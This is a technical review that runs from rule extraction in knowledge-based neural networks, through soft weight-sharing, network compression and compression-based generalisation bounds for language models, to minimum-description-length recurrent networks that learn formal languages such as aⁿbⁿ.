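The promoter network had about 3,000 links, and NofM reduced it to nine rules. One of them requires three of five particular nucleotides at a binding site. Five of the nine remained weighted sums, because they combined several groups of links. Towell and Shavlik admit that the rules are "somewhat murky", though far easier to understand than the network. Reading the rules still showed them that the starting conditions on the twist of the DNA helix were gone. A program that revises rules directly had also dropped these conditions, which suggests that nucleotides outside the two main binding sites matter less than biologists had supposed.

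Nobody knew the correct rules for promoters, so Towell and Shavlik also used artificial problems with known answers. In one, an example belongs to the class if exactly two of six features have a certain value. Ordinary rules need fifteen cases of six conditions each to express this, but counting rules need only "at least two but not at least three". They gave KBANN slightly wrong versions of the rule and trained the networks on examples. Whenever NofM succeeded, it recovered the exact rule. But for seven of the fifteen wrong versions, the networks failed to learn even their training examples, and NofM rarely recovers a rule that the network has not learned.

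### Clustering the weights of ordinary networks

NofM needs weights that already lie in groups. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, explains that the weights of a KBANN network start near 4, −4 and 0 and stay fairly clustered during training. An ordinary network starts from random weights, and training does not push them into groups. If the weights into a unit are spread out, a strict grouping leaves most links in groups of their own, so a rule can't simply count how many inputs are active. A loose grouping averages dissimilar weights, which changes what the unit does. Craven reports that when Towell tried NofM on ordinary networks in 1991, it did not produce small sets of accurate rules.

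Towell and Shavlik had noted that grouping the links has much the same effect as Nowlan and Hinton's soft weight-sharing, and they suggested combining the two. Craven and Shavlik did this in *Learning Symbolic Rules Using Artificial Neural Networks* (1993). They trained ordinary networks with soft weight-sharing, so that the weights clustered without any starting rules, and then applied NofM. They report that the extracted rules generalised better than C4.5's and were "reasonably comprehensible".

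Craven's thesis describes the combined method in more detail. Nowlan and Hinton used one mixture of Gaussians for all the weights in a network. Craven gave each hidden and output unit its own mixture of five Gaussians, because NofM works on one unit at a time and requires the weights into that unit to form groups. Each mixture has 14 free parameters, so the mixtures add 294 parameters to a network with 20 hidden units and one output. Craven chose the balance between training error and penalty by cross-validation, testing each setting on parts of the training data held back in turn.

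Craven tested the method on promoters and on NETtalk, a dataset of English word pronunciations. This time the promoter network received no starting rules. In both domains the extracted rules were nearly as accurate as the networks and more accurate than C4.5's rules and trees. The comparison was reasonably fair to C4.5, since Craven tuned its settings by cross-validation too. The NETtalk result is some evidence that the advantage is not limited to DNA.

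The greater accuracy does not seem to have required much longer rules. In *Understanding Neural Networks via Rule Extraction and Pruning*, Craven and Shavlik describe the extracted rules as comparable to C4.5's in complexity and understandability. They also added a step that prunes conditions from the finished rules, and found that it made the rules easier to understand and more accurate on new cases. Some of the conditions that survived the clustering and the removal of groups were therefore unnecessary or harmful.

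### Fitting templates to the weights

Soft weight-sharing clusters the weights during training to make the network readable. Alexander and Mozer, in *Template-Based Algorithms for Connectionist Rule Extraction*, instead look for the counting rule closest to the weights a unit already has. For the rule "n of these m conditions" with inputs of 0 or 1, the ideal unit has m weights equal to some number p, every other weight at zero, and a threshold of (n − ½)p, halfway between the sum for n − 1 true conditions and the sum for n. Alexander and Mozer call this pattern a weight template. For each candidate rule, their program finds the p that brings the template closest to the actual weights and bias, then keeps the closest template overall.

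This method also gives "2 of {A, C, F}" for Towell and Shavlik's unit Z. The best p is about 6.6, and the squared distance between template and unit is 2.9% of the sum of the unit's squared weights and squared bias. The template for "all of A, C and F" has an error of only 4.6%, but it gives a different answer whenever exactly two of the three are on. A small error therefore does not guarantee that a template behaves like the unit.

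A unit with ten inputs has 393,660 possible counting rules, and one with twenty has more than 46 billion. Alexander and Mozer show that if the inputs are −1 and +1 instead of 0 and 1, the program needs to try at most one template for each pair of n and m, using the m weights that are largest in absolute value. This leaves 30 templates for ten inputs and 110 for twenty.

They compared the rules with the networks on test cases from three sets of real data:

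| Task | Network correct (%) | Rules correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising promoters | 94.2 | 87.6 |
| Predicting a US politician's party from votes | 95.7 | 95.9 |
| Diagnosing breast tumours | 95.8 | 95.2 |

The rules lost almost no accuracy on votes and tumours but more than six percentage points on promoters. The very short promoter rule classifies a sequence as a promoter if it has at least 5 of 13 listed nucleotides in the right positions. Alexander and Mozer put the accuracy of Towell and Shavlik's promoter rules at 93–96%. The difference probably arises because a basic template allows only one size of nonzero weight, whereas NofM can keep several groups with different averages, as it did in five of its nine promoter rules.

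Alexander and Mozer accept that NofM should usually be more accurate. They object that it takes a lot of computation, depends on having the training examples, and often produces a weighted sum that people find hard to reason about. One promoter rule they quote adds and subtracts seven weighted counts, and with that many groups, equal weights within each group do not help a reader much.

### Switches, names and readers

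Both methods treat each unit as either on or off, but an ordinary unit's output varies smoothly. With one heavy input and all four light inputs on, the sum into Z is 10.5, just below the bias. Under the extracted rule, Z is off, yet the standard S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 gives an output of 0.40. Two heavy inputs alone give 0.79, which is not fully on. Towell and Shavlik make the curve at least five times as steep when they retrain the biases. This would change the two outputs to about 0.12 and more than 0.99, but the rules would then describe a modified network. Craven notes that the hidden units of trained networks often take intermediate values, and that in a task with several classes even the output units need not be near 0 or 1, because the largest output determines the class.

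A readable rule also needs names for its conditions. In a KBANN network, the hidden units are named after concepts in the starting rules, and those names remain correct only if training doesn't change what the units respond to. Towell and Shavlik found that units usually kept their meanings, but they acknowledge that a unit's meaning can change when the starting rules lack a concept that the task requires.

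In *Constructive Induction in Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, Towell, Craven and Shavlik (1991) added hidden units with near-zero random weights to a splice-junction network. These units had no names, so they had to label each one by the stretch of DNA it covered. They also had to reverse the signs of some units to avoid double negatives, and steepen some output curves until the units behaved like switches. The rules were short, with at most six conditions, and 14 of the 20 conditions in a typical set recurred in at least six of the nine other training runs. Some of that agreement is unsurprising because any two runs shared 89% of their training examples.

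It is less certain whether people understood the rules, because the evidence is mostly counts of rules and conditions. Towell and Shavlik compared these counts with those for the starting rules. NofM produced fewer rules and about as many conditions, while the subset method produced 322 rules for promoters and 364 for splice junctions. Craven also used the size of a rule set as a proxy for comprehensibility, but he points out that the result can depend on how one counts. A condition at the top of a decision tree appears once in the tree but is repeated in every rule made from it, so counting conditions in the rules makes the tree look more complicated than it is. Size also doesn't measure how hard each condition is to judge, and a single counting rule can cover hundreds of inputs.

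Craven also objects that extracting rules unit by unit produces more rules for a larger network, even when it computes nothing more complicated. He adds that networks often spread one useful feature over several hidden units, so the rules for any single unit don't correspond to that feature. He also argues that if an ordinary network learns a task best, extracting rules from a network trained with an extra penalty explains a different and possibly worse network and leaves the ordinary one unexplained.

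In *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks*, Craven and Shavlik instead run the network on many inputs and use a program to learn rules from its outputs. Craven's later program, Trepan, builds decision trees in this way and works on almost any classifier because it doesn't use the weights. For the same reason, a Trepan tree can match a network's outputs while computing them differently.

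## Soft weight-sharing as compression of larger networks

Craven and Shavlik clustered weights so that people could read rules from them. Later researchers used the same kind of clustering to store networks in fewer bits. The theory goes back to 1993, when Hinton and van Camp showed that a weight takes fewer bits to send if the network can tolerate noise in that weight.

### The price of a noisy weight

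Hinton and van Camp replace the single value of each weight with a Gaussian, called the weight's posterior, and training adjusts its mean and spread. A wide posterior means that the network works about as well with any value in a broad range. The "bits-back" argument shows that such a weight takes fewer bits to send than a single value, even though it has a spread as well as a mean. *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding* (Honkela and Valpola, 2004) credits the argument first to Wallace in 1990 and then to Hinton and van Camp.

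The sender uses a string of random bits to pick a precise value for the weight from its posterior. The sender then transmits this value, coded under a prior that both sides have agreed on, followed by the corrections to the network's outputs. The receiver then has the inputs and the correct outputs, and can repeat the training to arrive at the same posterior. From the posterior and the chosen value, the receiver can work out which random bits the sender used. Those bits could have been a compressed photograph, which the receiver would then have as well, so the length of the string should be subtracted from the number of bits needed to send the weight.

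What remains, on average, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between posterior and prior, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. For a posterior with mean μ_q and standard deviation σ_q and a prior with mean μ_p and standard deviation σ_p, it is

net cost = log(σ_p/σ_q) + [σ_q² − σ_p² + (μ_p − μ_q)²] / 2σ_p²

in units of about 1.44 bits. Take a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a weight whose posterior has a mean of 0.5. If the sender rounds values to steps of 0.001, the average costs are:

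| Standard deviation of the posterior | Bits sent | Bits recovered | Net cost in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11.5 | 5.4 | 6.1 |
| 0.1 | 11.5 | 8.7 | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 11.7 | 11.0 | 0.6 |

Increasing the noise in a weight tenfold saves about 3.3 bits. The size of the rounding step makes no difference, because a finer step adds equally to the bits sent and the bits recovered. A weight whose posterior is identical to the prior takes no net bits to send and carries no information.

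If the prior is a learned mixture, as in soft weight-sharing, Hinton and van Camp define a weight's description length as −log Σᵢ πᵢ exp(−Gᵢ), where Gᵢ is its net description length under cluster i and πᵢ is that cluster's mixing proportion. The description length is short if the weight lies close to any cluster with a large mixing proportion.

They tried this on predicting the effectiveness of peptide molecules from 128 measurements, using a network with 521 weights and only 105 training cases. With a mixture of five Gaussians, the weights formed three fairly sharp clusters, and the squared error on 420 test cases was 0.286 of the error from always guessing the average. The same network had a relative error of 0.967 without a penalty and 0.317 with ordinary weight decay. The advantage over weight decay is small and comes from one task, using the best of five runs as judged by the cost function.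 A linear model reached 0.291, but only with a penalty tuned on the test data.

In the same experiment, the solution with the shortest total description was a network in which all the weights except the output bias had the same negative value. It predicted no better than guessing the average. To avoid this solution, Hinton and van Camp had to start with 5% of the penalty and raise it in stages, which produced a better predictor with a longer description. They call this "a serious embarrassment" either for the minimum description length principle or for their way of describing the weights.

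### Separate steps and a single procedure

Bits-back coding is impractical for putting a network on a phone, because the phone would need the training inputs and have to repeat the training. Han and colleagues used a more direct method in 2015. They removed every connection whose weight fell below a threshold and retrained the rest. They then ran k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, on the remaining weights of each layer and replaced each weight with the centre of its cluster. In further training, they added up the gradients of all the weights in a cluster and used the sum to update their shared value. The stored network consists of a codebook of shared values and, for each remaining connection, a short code that points to one of them. Huffman coding, which gives the most common codes the fewest bits, saved another 20–30%.

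Pruning or clustering alone could shrink the network to about 8% of its original size before accuracy began to drop sharply, while the two together shrank it to 3% with no loss of accuracy. But because the steps run in sequence, a pruned connection cannot return, and a weight cannot change clusters after k-means has assigned it.

Ullrich, Meeds and Welling (2017), in *Soft Weight-Sharing for Neural Network Compression*, postpone both decisions until the end. They give each weight one precise value instead of an adjustable amount of noise, so the divergence reduces, up to a constant, to the negative log of the prior, which is Nowlan and Hinton's original mixture penalty.

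The method starts from a trained network and adds a mixture of 17 Gaussians. One has its centre fixed at zero and its mixing proportion fixed at 0.999, which amounts to expecting that 999 weights in 1,000 are unnecessary. The other 16 start at even intervals across the range of the trained weights and share the remaining 0.001. Retraining then adjusts the weights and the mixture's free parameters together, with the penalty multiplied by 0.005 so it does not overwhelm the training error.

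Clusters that end up almost on top of each other are redundant, so the program merges them. The new cluster's proportion is the sum of the old ones, and its centre is their average, weighted by proportion:

μ_new = (πᵢμᵢ + πⱼμⱼ) / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

For example, clusters at 0.30 and 0.36 with proportions of 0.0002 and 0.0001 merge into one cluster at 0.32. In one run on a small network, the number of important Gaussians fell from 17 to about six during training. Finally, the program sets each weight to the centre of the cluster with the most responsibility for it.

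This last step both prunes the weights and quantises them, restricting them to a short list of values. It removes weights assigned to the cluster at zero and gives each of the others one of the remaining shared values. The large proportion at zero makes pruning more likely. Suppose a cluster at 0.3 has a proportion of 0.0001, and both it and the zero cluster have a standard deviation of 0.05. A weight of 0.20 is closer to 0.3 than to 0, but the zero cluster has 96% of the responsibility for it, so the program removes it. Only weights above about 0.23 go to the cluster at 0.3. During retraining, however, the training error can still push a useful weight past that point.

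The amount of pruning also varies from layer to layer without anyone setting a threshold. In a first trial on a network with three layers of weights, the procedure removed 96% of the weights in the first layer, 90% in the second and 18% in the last. Ullrich and colleagues conclude that the share removed depends mainly on how many weights a layer has.

In the trial, the Gaussians also eventually collapsed, as they can in the original method, and a weight inside a collapsed Gaussian could not leave it. Ullrich and colleagues recommend adding a prior that keeps the variances from collapsing. This is roughly the regulariser for the regulariser that Pearlmutter had joked about. Training is also sensitive to how fast the mixture adapts, because if the clusters tighten too soon, some weights are left outside them.

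### Compression rates

Ullrich and colleagues compared their method with Deep Compression and with dynamic network surgery, a pruning method that Guo, Yao and Chen published in 2016. The two LeNets are small networks that recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, and the ResNet classifies small photographs. The table also includes Han and colleagues' results for AlexNet and VGG-16, which are much larger image classifiers.

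| Network | Weights | Method | Test error before and after (%) | Weights left (%) | Compression factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-300-100 | 0.27 million | Deep Compression | 1.64 → 1.58 | 8.0 | 40 |
| | | Dynamic network surgery | 2.28 → 1.99 | 1.8 | 56 |
| | | Soft weight-sharing | 1.89 → 1.94 | 4.3 | 64 |
| LeNet-5 | 0.43 million | Deep Compression | 0.80 → 0.74 | 8.0 | 39 |
| | | Dynamic network surgery | 0.91 → 0.91 | 0.9 | 108 |
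| | | Soft weight-sharing | 0.88 → 0.97 | 0.5 | 162 |
| ResNet | 2.7 million | Soft weight-sharing | 6.48 → 8.50 | 6.6 | 45 |
| AlexNet | 61 million | Deep Compression | 42.78 → 42.78 | 11 | 35 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | Deep Compression | 31.50 → 31.17 | 7.5 | 49 |

Soft weight-sharing compressed both LeNets the most, with only a small increase in error. LeNet-5 made nine more mistakes on 10,000 test images. The results are not quite comparable, though, because each group started from a differently trained network. Also, the compression factors for dynamic network surgery are close to those obtained by counting the remaining weights, so they probably include no saving from shared values.

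The results for larger networks are weaker. The ResNet made about 30% more mistakes after compression, and Ullrich and colleagues had no results from other methods to compare this with. For VGG-16, their algorithm was too slow to use. They proposed estimating the penalty from a random sample of the weights at each step, but had not tested this. As of 2017, the separate steps, but not the single procedure, had worked on networks with over a hundred million weights.

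Federici, Ullrich and Welling (2017), in *Improved Bayesian Compression*, brought back adjustable noise by combining soft weight-sharing with variational dropout, which learns how much noise each weight can tolerate and removes the weights that are almost all noise. When they used variational dropout alone, they removed a weight if the standard deviation of its noise was more than about 4.4 times the weight's value. In the combined method, they trained with the noise first, then added the mixture penalty.

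| Method | LeNet-300-100: accuracy (%) | Compression factor | LeNet-5: accuracy (%) | Compression factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | 98.39 | 1 | 99.13 | 1 |
| Soft weight-sharing | 98.16 | 34 | 99.01 | 84 |
| Variational dropout | 98.05 | 131 | 99.09 | 349 |
| Both | 98.24 | 161 | 99.14 | 482 |

Most of the gain comes from variational dropout, which on its own left 1.6% and 0.7% of the weights. Adding the mixture penalty improved the compression factor by 23% and 38%. Federici and colleagues' runs of soft weight-sharing reached factors of 34 and 84, about half of what the earlier paper had reported for the same two architectures. Two of the three authors had also written the earlier paper, so unfamiliarity with the method probably doesn't explain the difference. The factor probably depends a good deal on the settings. Ullrich and colleagues had searched over 13 of them and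 found little in common among the best results.

### Codebooks in language models

The usual way to compress a language model's weights is post-training quantisation, which rounds the trained model's weights to a small set of values. According to *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026), it gives the best performance per bit of any method that compresses a language model's parameters directly. The best versions need four bits or fewer per weight and lose little accuracy. Four bits can encode 16 values, about as many as the 17 Gaussians used by Ullrich and colleagues.

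In soft weight-sharing, however, the clusters and the weights move towards each other during training. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) describes quantisation in general as a codebook of at most 2^b values for b bits, plus numbers such as scales that convert the codes back into weights. Methods such as GPTQ and QuIP still take the network's behaviour into account when rounding. They choose codes to change the model's outputs as little as possible, even if that means not rounding every weight to the nearest value.

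A network with sixteen codes can also have more than sixteen distinct weights, because different parts of the network can have different scales. The code 3 stands for 0.03 where the scale is 0.01 and for 0.06 where it is 0.02. QuIP multiplies each weight matrix by random rotations before rounding it, which makes the rounding less harmful. Each code then stands for a blend of many weights instead of the weight of a single connection. This kind of compression saves memory but loses the grouping of similar connections that Towell and Shavlik relied on.

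### Compressed size and generalisation

Language models with billions of free weights can generalise well, which suggests that overfitting does not depend mainly on the number of weights. Hinton and van Camp's condition for good generalisation was that the weights should contain much less *information* than the correct outputs of the training cases. A large network can meet this condition if its weights can be described briefly.

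Older theory could not make use of that. It bounded the gap between training and test error by the flexibility of the whole class of networks. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues explain in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) that neural networks are flexible enough to fit randomly chosen labels. The resulting bounds are vacuous, meaning they guarantee nothing better than random guessing.

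Bounds based on compressed size concern the particular network that training has found. Take one network chosen before anyone has seen the data. The probability that its true error rate exceeds its error rate on m independent examples by more than g is at most exp(−2mg²). Training, however, picks a network after seeing the data, so the guarantee must hold for every network it could have picked. To arrange this, one fixes a code in advance and allows a network with a description of L bits a failure probability of 2^(−L) × δ. In a code where no description is the beginning of another, these probabilities add up to at most δ. Setting exp(−2mg²) equal to 2^(−L) × δ and solving for g gives

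true error ≤ training error + √[(L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m]

with probability at least 1 − δ. Suppose a network has 100,000 weights, a million training examples and a training error of 10%, and let δ be 0.05. At 32 bits per weight, L is 3.2 million and the square root is 1.05, so the bound exceeds 100% and says nothing. If a compressed version takes 80,000 bits and still has a training error of 10%, the square root is 0.17 and the true error is at most 27%. Both versions have 100,000 weights, but that number does not appear in the formula.

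A bound computed from training data is valid only if the description length L counts everything the receiver needs, including any codebook learned from the data. A result on test cases does not have this requirement.

Lotfi and colleagues were the first to obtain a non-vacuous bound of this type for language models. They measured performance by the average number of bits needed to encode the next token (a word or part of a word), which is lower for a model that predicts better. The formula requires a loss with an upper limit, so they mixed the model's predictions with a small amount of uniform guessing. They started from random weights that anyone can regenerate from a seed, and trained only a fairly short list of numbers, which fixed random matrices expanded into changes to the large weight matrices, so only the list had to be compressed.

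However, the resulting model was poor. For the version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, the method guaranteed a loss of at most 12.12 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for random guessing, but the model often wrote ungrammatical text. Its loss on validation data was 10.53 bits per token. An ordinarily trained GPT-2 had a validation loss of only 4.35, yet its bound was 70.76, which is worse than guessing. A vacuous bound is therefore no evidence that a model fails to generalise, and may only mean that nobody has found a short description of the model.

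A second paper, *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024), counted every token as an example instead of every document. With many more examples, the compressed model could be much larger, and quantising an ordinary model after training compressed it enough.

| Quantised model | Parameters | Guaranteed bits per token | Random guessing |
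|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 7.61 | 15.62 |
| LLaMA2, 2 bits per weight | 7 billion | 4.28 | 14.97 |
| LLaMA2, 2 bits per weight | 13 billion | 4.51 | 14.97 |
| LLaMA2, 2 bits per weight | 70 billion | 6.39 | 14.97 |

These models write good text, but the guarantee covers only new continuations of passages that occur in the training data, not new passages. Lotfi and colleagues reply that many continuations are possible at most points in a text, so memorising the training data would not be enough to achieve such a bound. That is reasonable, but the guarantee still leaves out much of what people ordinarily mean by generalisation.

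The table also shows the bound getting worse as the LLaMA2 models grow, even though larger models usually predict better. At two bits per weight, a model with 70 billion weights takes ten times as many bits as one with 7 billion, while the dataset stays the same size. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, studied models whose training data grow in proportion to their size. They found that the error from quantisation and the variance of the loss both fall as these models grow, which implies a smaller gap between training and test performance.

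Qiu and colleagues count the bits needed to reproduce a model's training rather than the bits per weight. The sender and receiver start with identical copies of an untrained student model, which generates candidate texts for its own training. A teacher model that has learned from real data determines which candidate the student trains on next. The sender transmits only that candidate's number, and the receiver regenerates the text from a shared random seed and makes the same update. Each step takes roughly as many bits as the divergence between the teacher's distribution and the student's, the same quantity that gave the net number of bits for a noisy weight. Qiu and colleagues compare the saving to bits-back coding.

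For models trained on data in proportion to their size, the description takes around one bit per parameter. The resulting bound is better than the one from four-bit quantisation, even if we assume that quantisation loses no accuracy, and it improves as the models grow. At a fixed level of performance, larger models have shorter descriptions than smaller ones. This is the clearest answer so far to the worry about counting weights. However, the description is of the student, which only approximates the teacher, and computing the description's length requires running the whole training process.

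All of these guarantees assume that new data come from the same source as the training data. They don't explain why training finds compressible networks, which Lotfi and colleagues called unclear in their first paper. They also don't show an inspector what a network computes. Qiu and colleagues point out that a model with billions of parameters, trained on only a few examples, must have a short description, although its weights are usually neither sparse nor otherwise simple. That description consists of instructions for repeating the training, and following them produces the same unreadable weights.

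### What is left to trace

Deep Compression reduced AlexNet from 240 to 6.9 megabytes but left 6.7 million connections. AlexNet's largest layer kept about 9% of its 38 million weights, or some 3.4 million connections. These share only 32 different values, so each value is used by over 100,000 connections on average. A reader who knows the 32 values still knows very little about what the layer does. The rest of the information is in the pattern of connections, which is why each remaining connection takes, after Huffman coding, about 3.2 bits for its position as well as about 4 for its value.

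The clusters also span a whole layer, whereas in Craven's method they span a single unit. In AlexNet's largest layer, a unit keeps about 830 incoming connections on average. With 32 shared values, its input is a sum of up to 32 weighted counts. One of Towell and Shavlik's promoter rules was hard to follow with only seven such counts.

Compression may also remove what an inspector is looking for. In their second paper, Lotfi and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on number sequences, some generated by short formulas and some random. With heavier quantisation, the models lost the random sequences much faster than the regular ones. An inspector who wanted to know what the original model had memorised might therefore not find it in the compressed version.

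The smallest networks come closest to being readable. After soft weight-sharing, LeNet-5 has about 2,000 nonzero weights, few enough to print. Ullrich and colleagues printed the filters in the first two layers as pictures and noticed that some columns in the second layer were almost empty, which suggested that some of that layer's feature maps were redundant. The empty columns were visible because so many weights were zero, and they would have been just as visible if the remaining weights had not shared values.

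## Small recurrent networks chosen by description length

LeNet-5 still had about 2,000 weights after compression. In *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2022) looked for networks small enough for a person to check every weight. They encoded each candidate network in bits, instead of using a smooth penalty, and searched for the one that minimised the length of the network plus the length of the data when encoded using that network. They describe the networks' inner workings as transparent and prove that some of them make no mistakes on any input.

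The tasks come from formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow an exact rule. One of the simplest is aⁿbⁿ, some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, as in ab or aaabbb. A recurrent network reads such a string one symbol at a time and carries some of its values over to the next step. At each step it gives a probability for every possible next symbol, including a marker for the end of the string. To predict the end marker at the right moment, it has to keep track of how many a's it has read. Since the rule is known, a researcher can test whether the network has learned it or only predicts correctly at the lengths that occur in training.

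### Writing a network out in bits

The code lists the number of units, each unit's type, bias and activation function (the curve applied to the weighted sum), and the connections, marking whether each acts within a step or carries a value to the next. It writes each weight as a signed fraction. *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (Lan, Chemla and Katzir, 2024) uses the same code and gives an example. A whole number is written as a 1 for each of its binary digits, then a 0, then the digits, so the receiver can work out where the number ends. So 2 becomes 11010 and 5 becomes 1110101, and with one more bit for the sign, the weight +2/5 takes 13 bits.

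This code ranks weights very differently from weight decay, which formal-language researchers call L2:

| Weight | Fraction | Bits | Square of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/1 | 7 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1/10 | 13 | 0.01 |
| 0.02234 | 1,117/50,000 | 57 | 0.0005 |

L2 gives the first weight the largest penalty and the last one the smallest, while the code does the opposite. Lan, Chemla and Katzir argue that a very small weight can hide a lot of information in its later digits. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025) adds that a single weight could in principle hold an entire training text. The same objection applies to L1, which penalises the sum of the absolute weights and can push weights to exactly zero.

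A symbol that the network predicts with probability p takes −log₂ p bits to encode. In the experiments, another a follows with probability 0.7 and the a's stop with probability 0.3. A perfect network therefore encodes aabb in 2.77 bits: 0.51 for each a, 1.74 for the first b, and none for the second b and the end marker, which are certain. The lowest average any predictor can achieve over the whole language is 2.94 bits per string.

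Abudy and colleagues' results show the trade-off between the two lengths. A perfect network for aⁿbⁿ took 139 bits to describe and coded the training data in 1,532, for a total of 1,671. A network chosen without any penalty coded the same data in 1,488 bits but took 430 bits to describe, for a total of 1,918. It saved 44 bits on the data by fitting chance features of the training sample, but its description was 291 bits longer, and it was 13% worse than the optimum on test strings.

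Gradient descent cannot minimise this total because the description length changes in jumps and has no useful slope. Changing a weight from 1/2 to 0.5001 hardly alters the network's behaviour but raises the weight's length from 9 bits to 57, and a unit is either in the description or not. Lan, Geyer and colleagues therefore used a genetic algorithm. It keeps a population of networks, repeatedly draws two at random, and replaces the one with the longer total description by an altered copy of the other. An alteration may add or remove a unit or connection, or change a weight, bias or activation function. Many such populations evolve in parallel and occasionally exchange networks.

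### A network that counts

In *Benchmarking Neural Network Generalization for Grammar Induction* (Lan, Chemla and Katzir, 2023), this search found a network for aⁿbⁿ from only 100 training strings, the longest with n = 20. The network has one hidden unit, a ReLU, which outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that is positive and zero otherwise. A connection from the unit to itself carries its value from one symbol to the next, so the unit works as a counter.

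The following example uses round numbers, not the evolved weights, to show the mechanism. Suppose each a adds 1 to the unit and each b subtracts 1. After n a's and k b's, the unit holds n − k, the number of a's still unmatched. Let the output for b equal this count, and let the output for the end marker be fixed at ½ once the b's have begun. For every n, the output for b is then larger while any a is unmatched, because the count is at least 1. Once every a is matched, the count is 0 and the output for the end marker is larger.

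If each b subtracts 1.01 instead of 1, the count before the last b is 0.81 at n = 20. That is still above ½, so the network gets every training string right. From n = 52 on, the count before the last b is below ½, and the network ends the string one symbol early. Both networks fit the training data, but a weight of 1 takes 7 bits to encode and a weight of 1.01 takes 31. This is the best explanation of why a short description should lead to exact counting, and it works because the correct weights happen to be round numbers.

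The evolved network made no mistakes up to n = 35,000, where Lan and colleagues stopped because longer strings took too long to run. The benchmark paper has no proof for this particular network. The 2024 paper, however, lists all the weights of a network that Lan and colleagues built by hand, and these are enough for a complete argument. It is an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network whose memory is controlled by gates, and it has three memory cells. At each step the memory changes by

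cₜ = fₜ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ gₜ

where f and i are gates between 0 and 1 and g is the new input. The biases of both gates are 127, so the gates fall short of 1 by only about 10⁻⁵⁵, which a computer rounds to exactly 1. The memory then simply adds up its inputs. The start marker contributes (1, 1, 0), each a contributes (0, 0, 1) and each b contributes (0, 0, −1). A further gate passes on one cell, depending on the symbol just read:

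| Symbol just read | Memory | Value passed on | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start marker | 1, 1, 0 | first cell | a (0.7) or end (0.3) |
| k-th a | 1, 1, k | second cell | a (0.7) or b (0.3) |
| k-th b, with k < n | 1, 1, n − k | third cell, positive | b |
| n-th b | 1, 1, 0 | third cell, zero | end |

The third cell's value passes through tanh before it reaches the outputs, so a count of 1 becomes 0.76 and large counts become nearly 1. The output weights are scaled so that 0.76 gives b a probability above 0.999, and larger values give b a higher probability. When all the values passed on are zero, only the output biases are left, and they predict the end marker. The table covers every step of every valid string, so the network is right for any n that the computer can count to, which is about 16.8 million with 32-bit floating-point numbers.

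Of the networks discussed so far, these come closest to letting an inspector answer all three questions. The inspector can say what the counter holds and predict what the network will do on a new string. The inspector can also derive both from the weights, so there is no doubt that the account matches the computation.

### Beyond the training lengths

Earlier researchers had trained LSTMs on aⁿbⁿ with mixed results. According to the benchmark paper, a network trained in 2001 on 16,000 strings with n up to 30 was right up to n = 1,000, while LSTMs trained in 2018 with n up to 100 failed at n = 256. These studies used different criteria for success, so Lan and colleagues set a common test. A network trained on 1,000/b strings must be right on the 1,000 × b strings that follow the longest training string, and its score is the largest b for which it succeeds. They compared networks chosen by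 description length with LSTMs trained with L1, L2 or no penalty, and with two kinds of network that have an external memory.

| Language | Best of the standard networks | Chosen by description length |
|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 1,000 training strings, next 1,000 right | 100 training strings, next 10,000 right |
| aⁿbᵐcⁿ⁺ᵐ | failed | 250 training strings, next 4,000 right |
| Matched brackets of one kind (Dyck-1) | failed | 500 training strings, next 2,000 right |
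| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | failed | failed |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿdⁿ | failed | failed |
| Matched brackets of two kinds (Dyck-2) | failed | failed |

The ranking depends on requiring every predictable symbol to be right. If 99.5% accuracy is enough, all the networks get the top score on aⁿbⁿ. But so would a network that always predicts another b, because its single mistake at the end is less than 0.5% of the string when n is above 200. Under the looser criterion, the networks with external memory also do better than those chosen by description length on aⁿbⁿcⁿ and aⁿbⁿcⁿdⁿ.

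The comparison is also confounded because the genetic search could choose the architecture, while the standard networks had theirs fixed in advance. The 2024 paper avoids this by giving all the networks the same architecture as the hand-built LSTM. Lan and colleagues trained 3,360 configurations by gradient descent, with various penalties and other safeguards against overfitting. The best one, trained on strings with n up to 21, was right up to n = 72, but at n = 73 it began to accept strings with one b missing. One of its three memory cells counts, though imprecisely, and Lan and colleagues could not tell what the other two contribute.

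Whether this failure matters depends on what kind of generalisation one wants. The experiments generate strings with n of 73 or more with a combined probability of about five in a trillion, so the trained LSTM would almost never be given one in new data from the same source. Guarantees based on description length put no useful limit on mistakes at n = 73 either, because they cover only data from the same source. This is also true of the guarantee in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026), that a number of examples proportional to k/ε is enough to learn a k-bit rule to within an error of ε. The case for using description length on these tasks rests on finding the exact rule, which hardly changes ordinary test accuracy.

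### Starting from a perfect solution

A network may miss the exact rule because the search is poor or because another network scores better on the objective. To tell which, Lan and colleagues compared the scores of the hand-built LSTM and the best trained one. The two fit the training data almost equally well. Description length favours the hand-built network, at 3,920 bits against 5,880. L2, with λ = 1, favours the trained network, with a lowest score of 420 near it and about 372,000 near the hand-built one. L1 also favours the trained network, so minimising either penalty would lead away from the perfect hand-built one.

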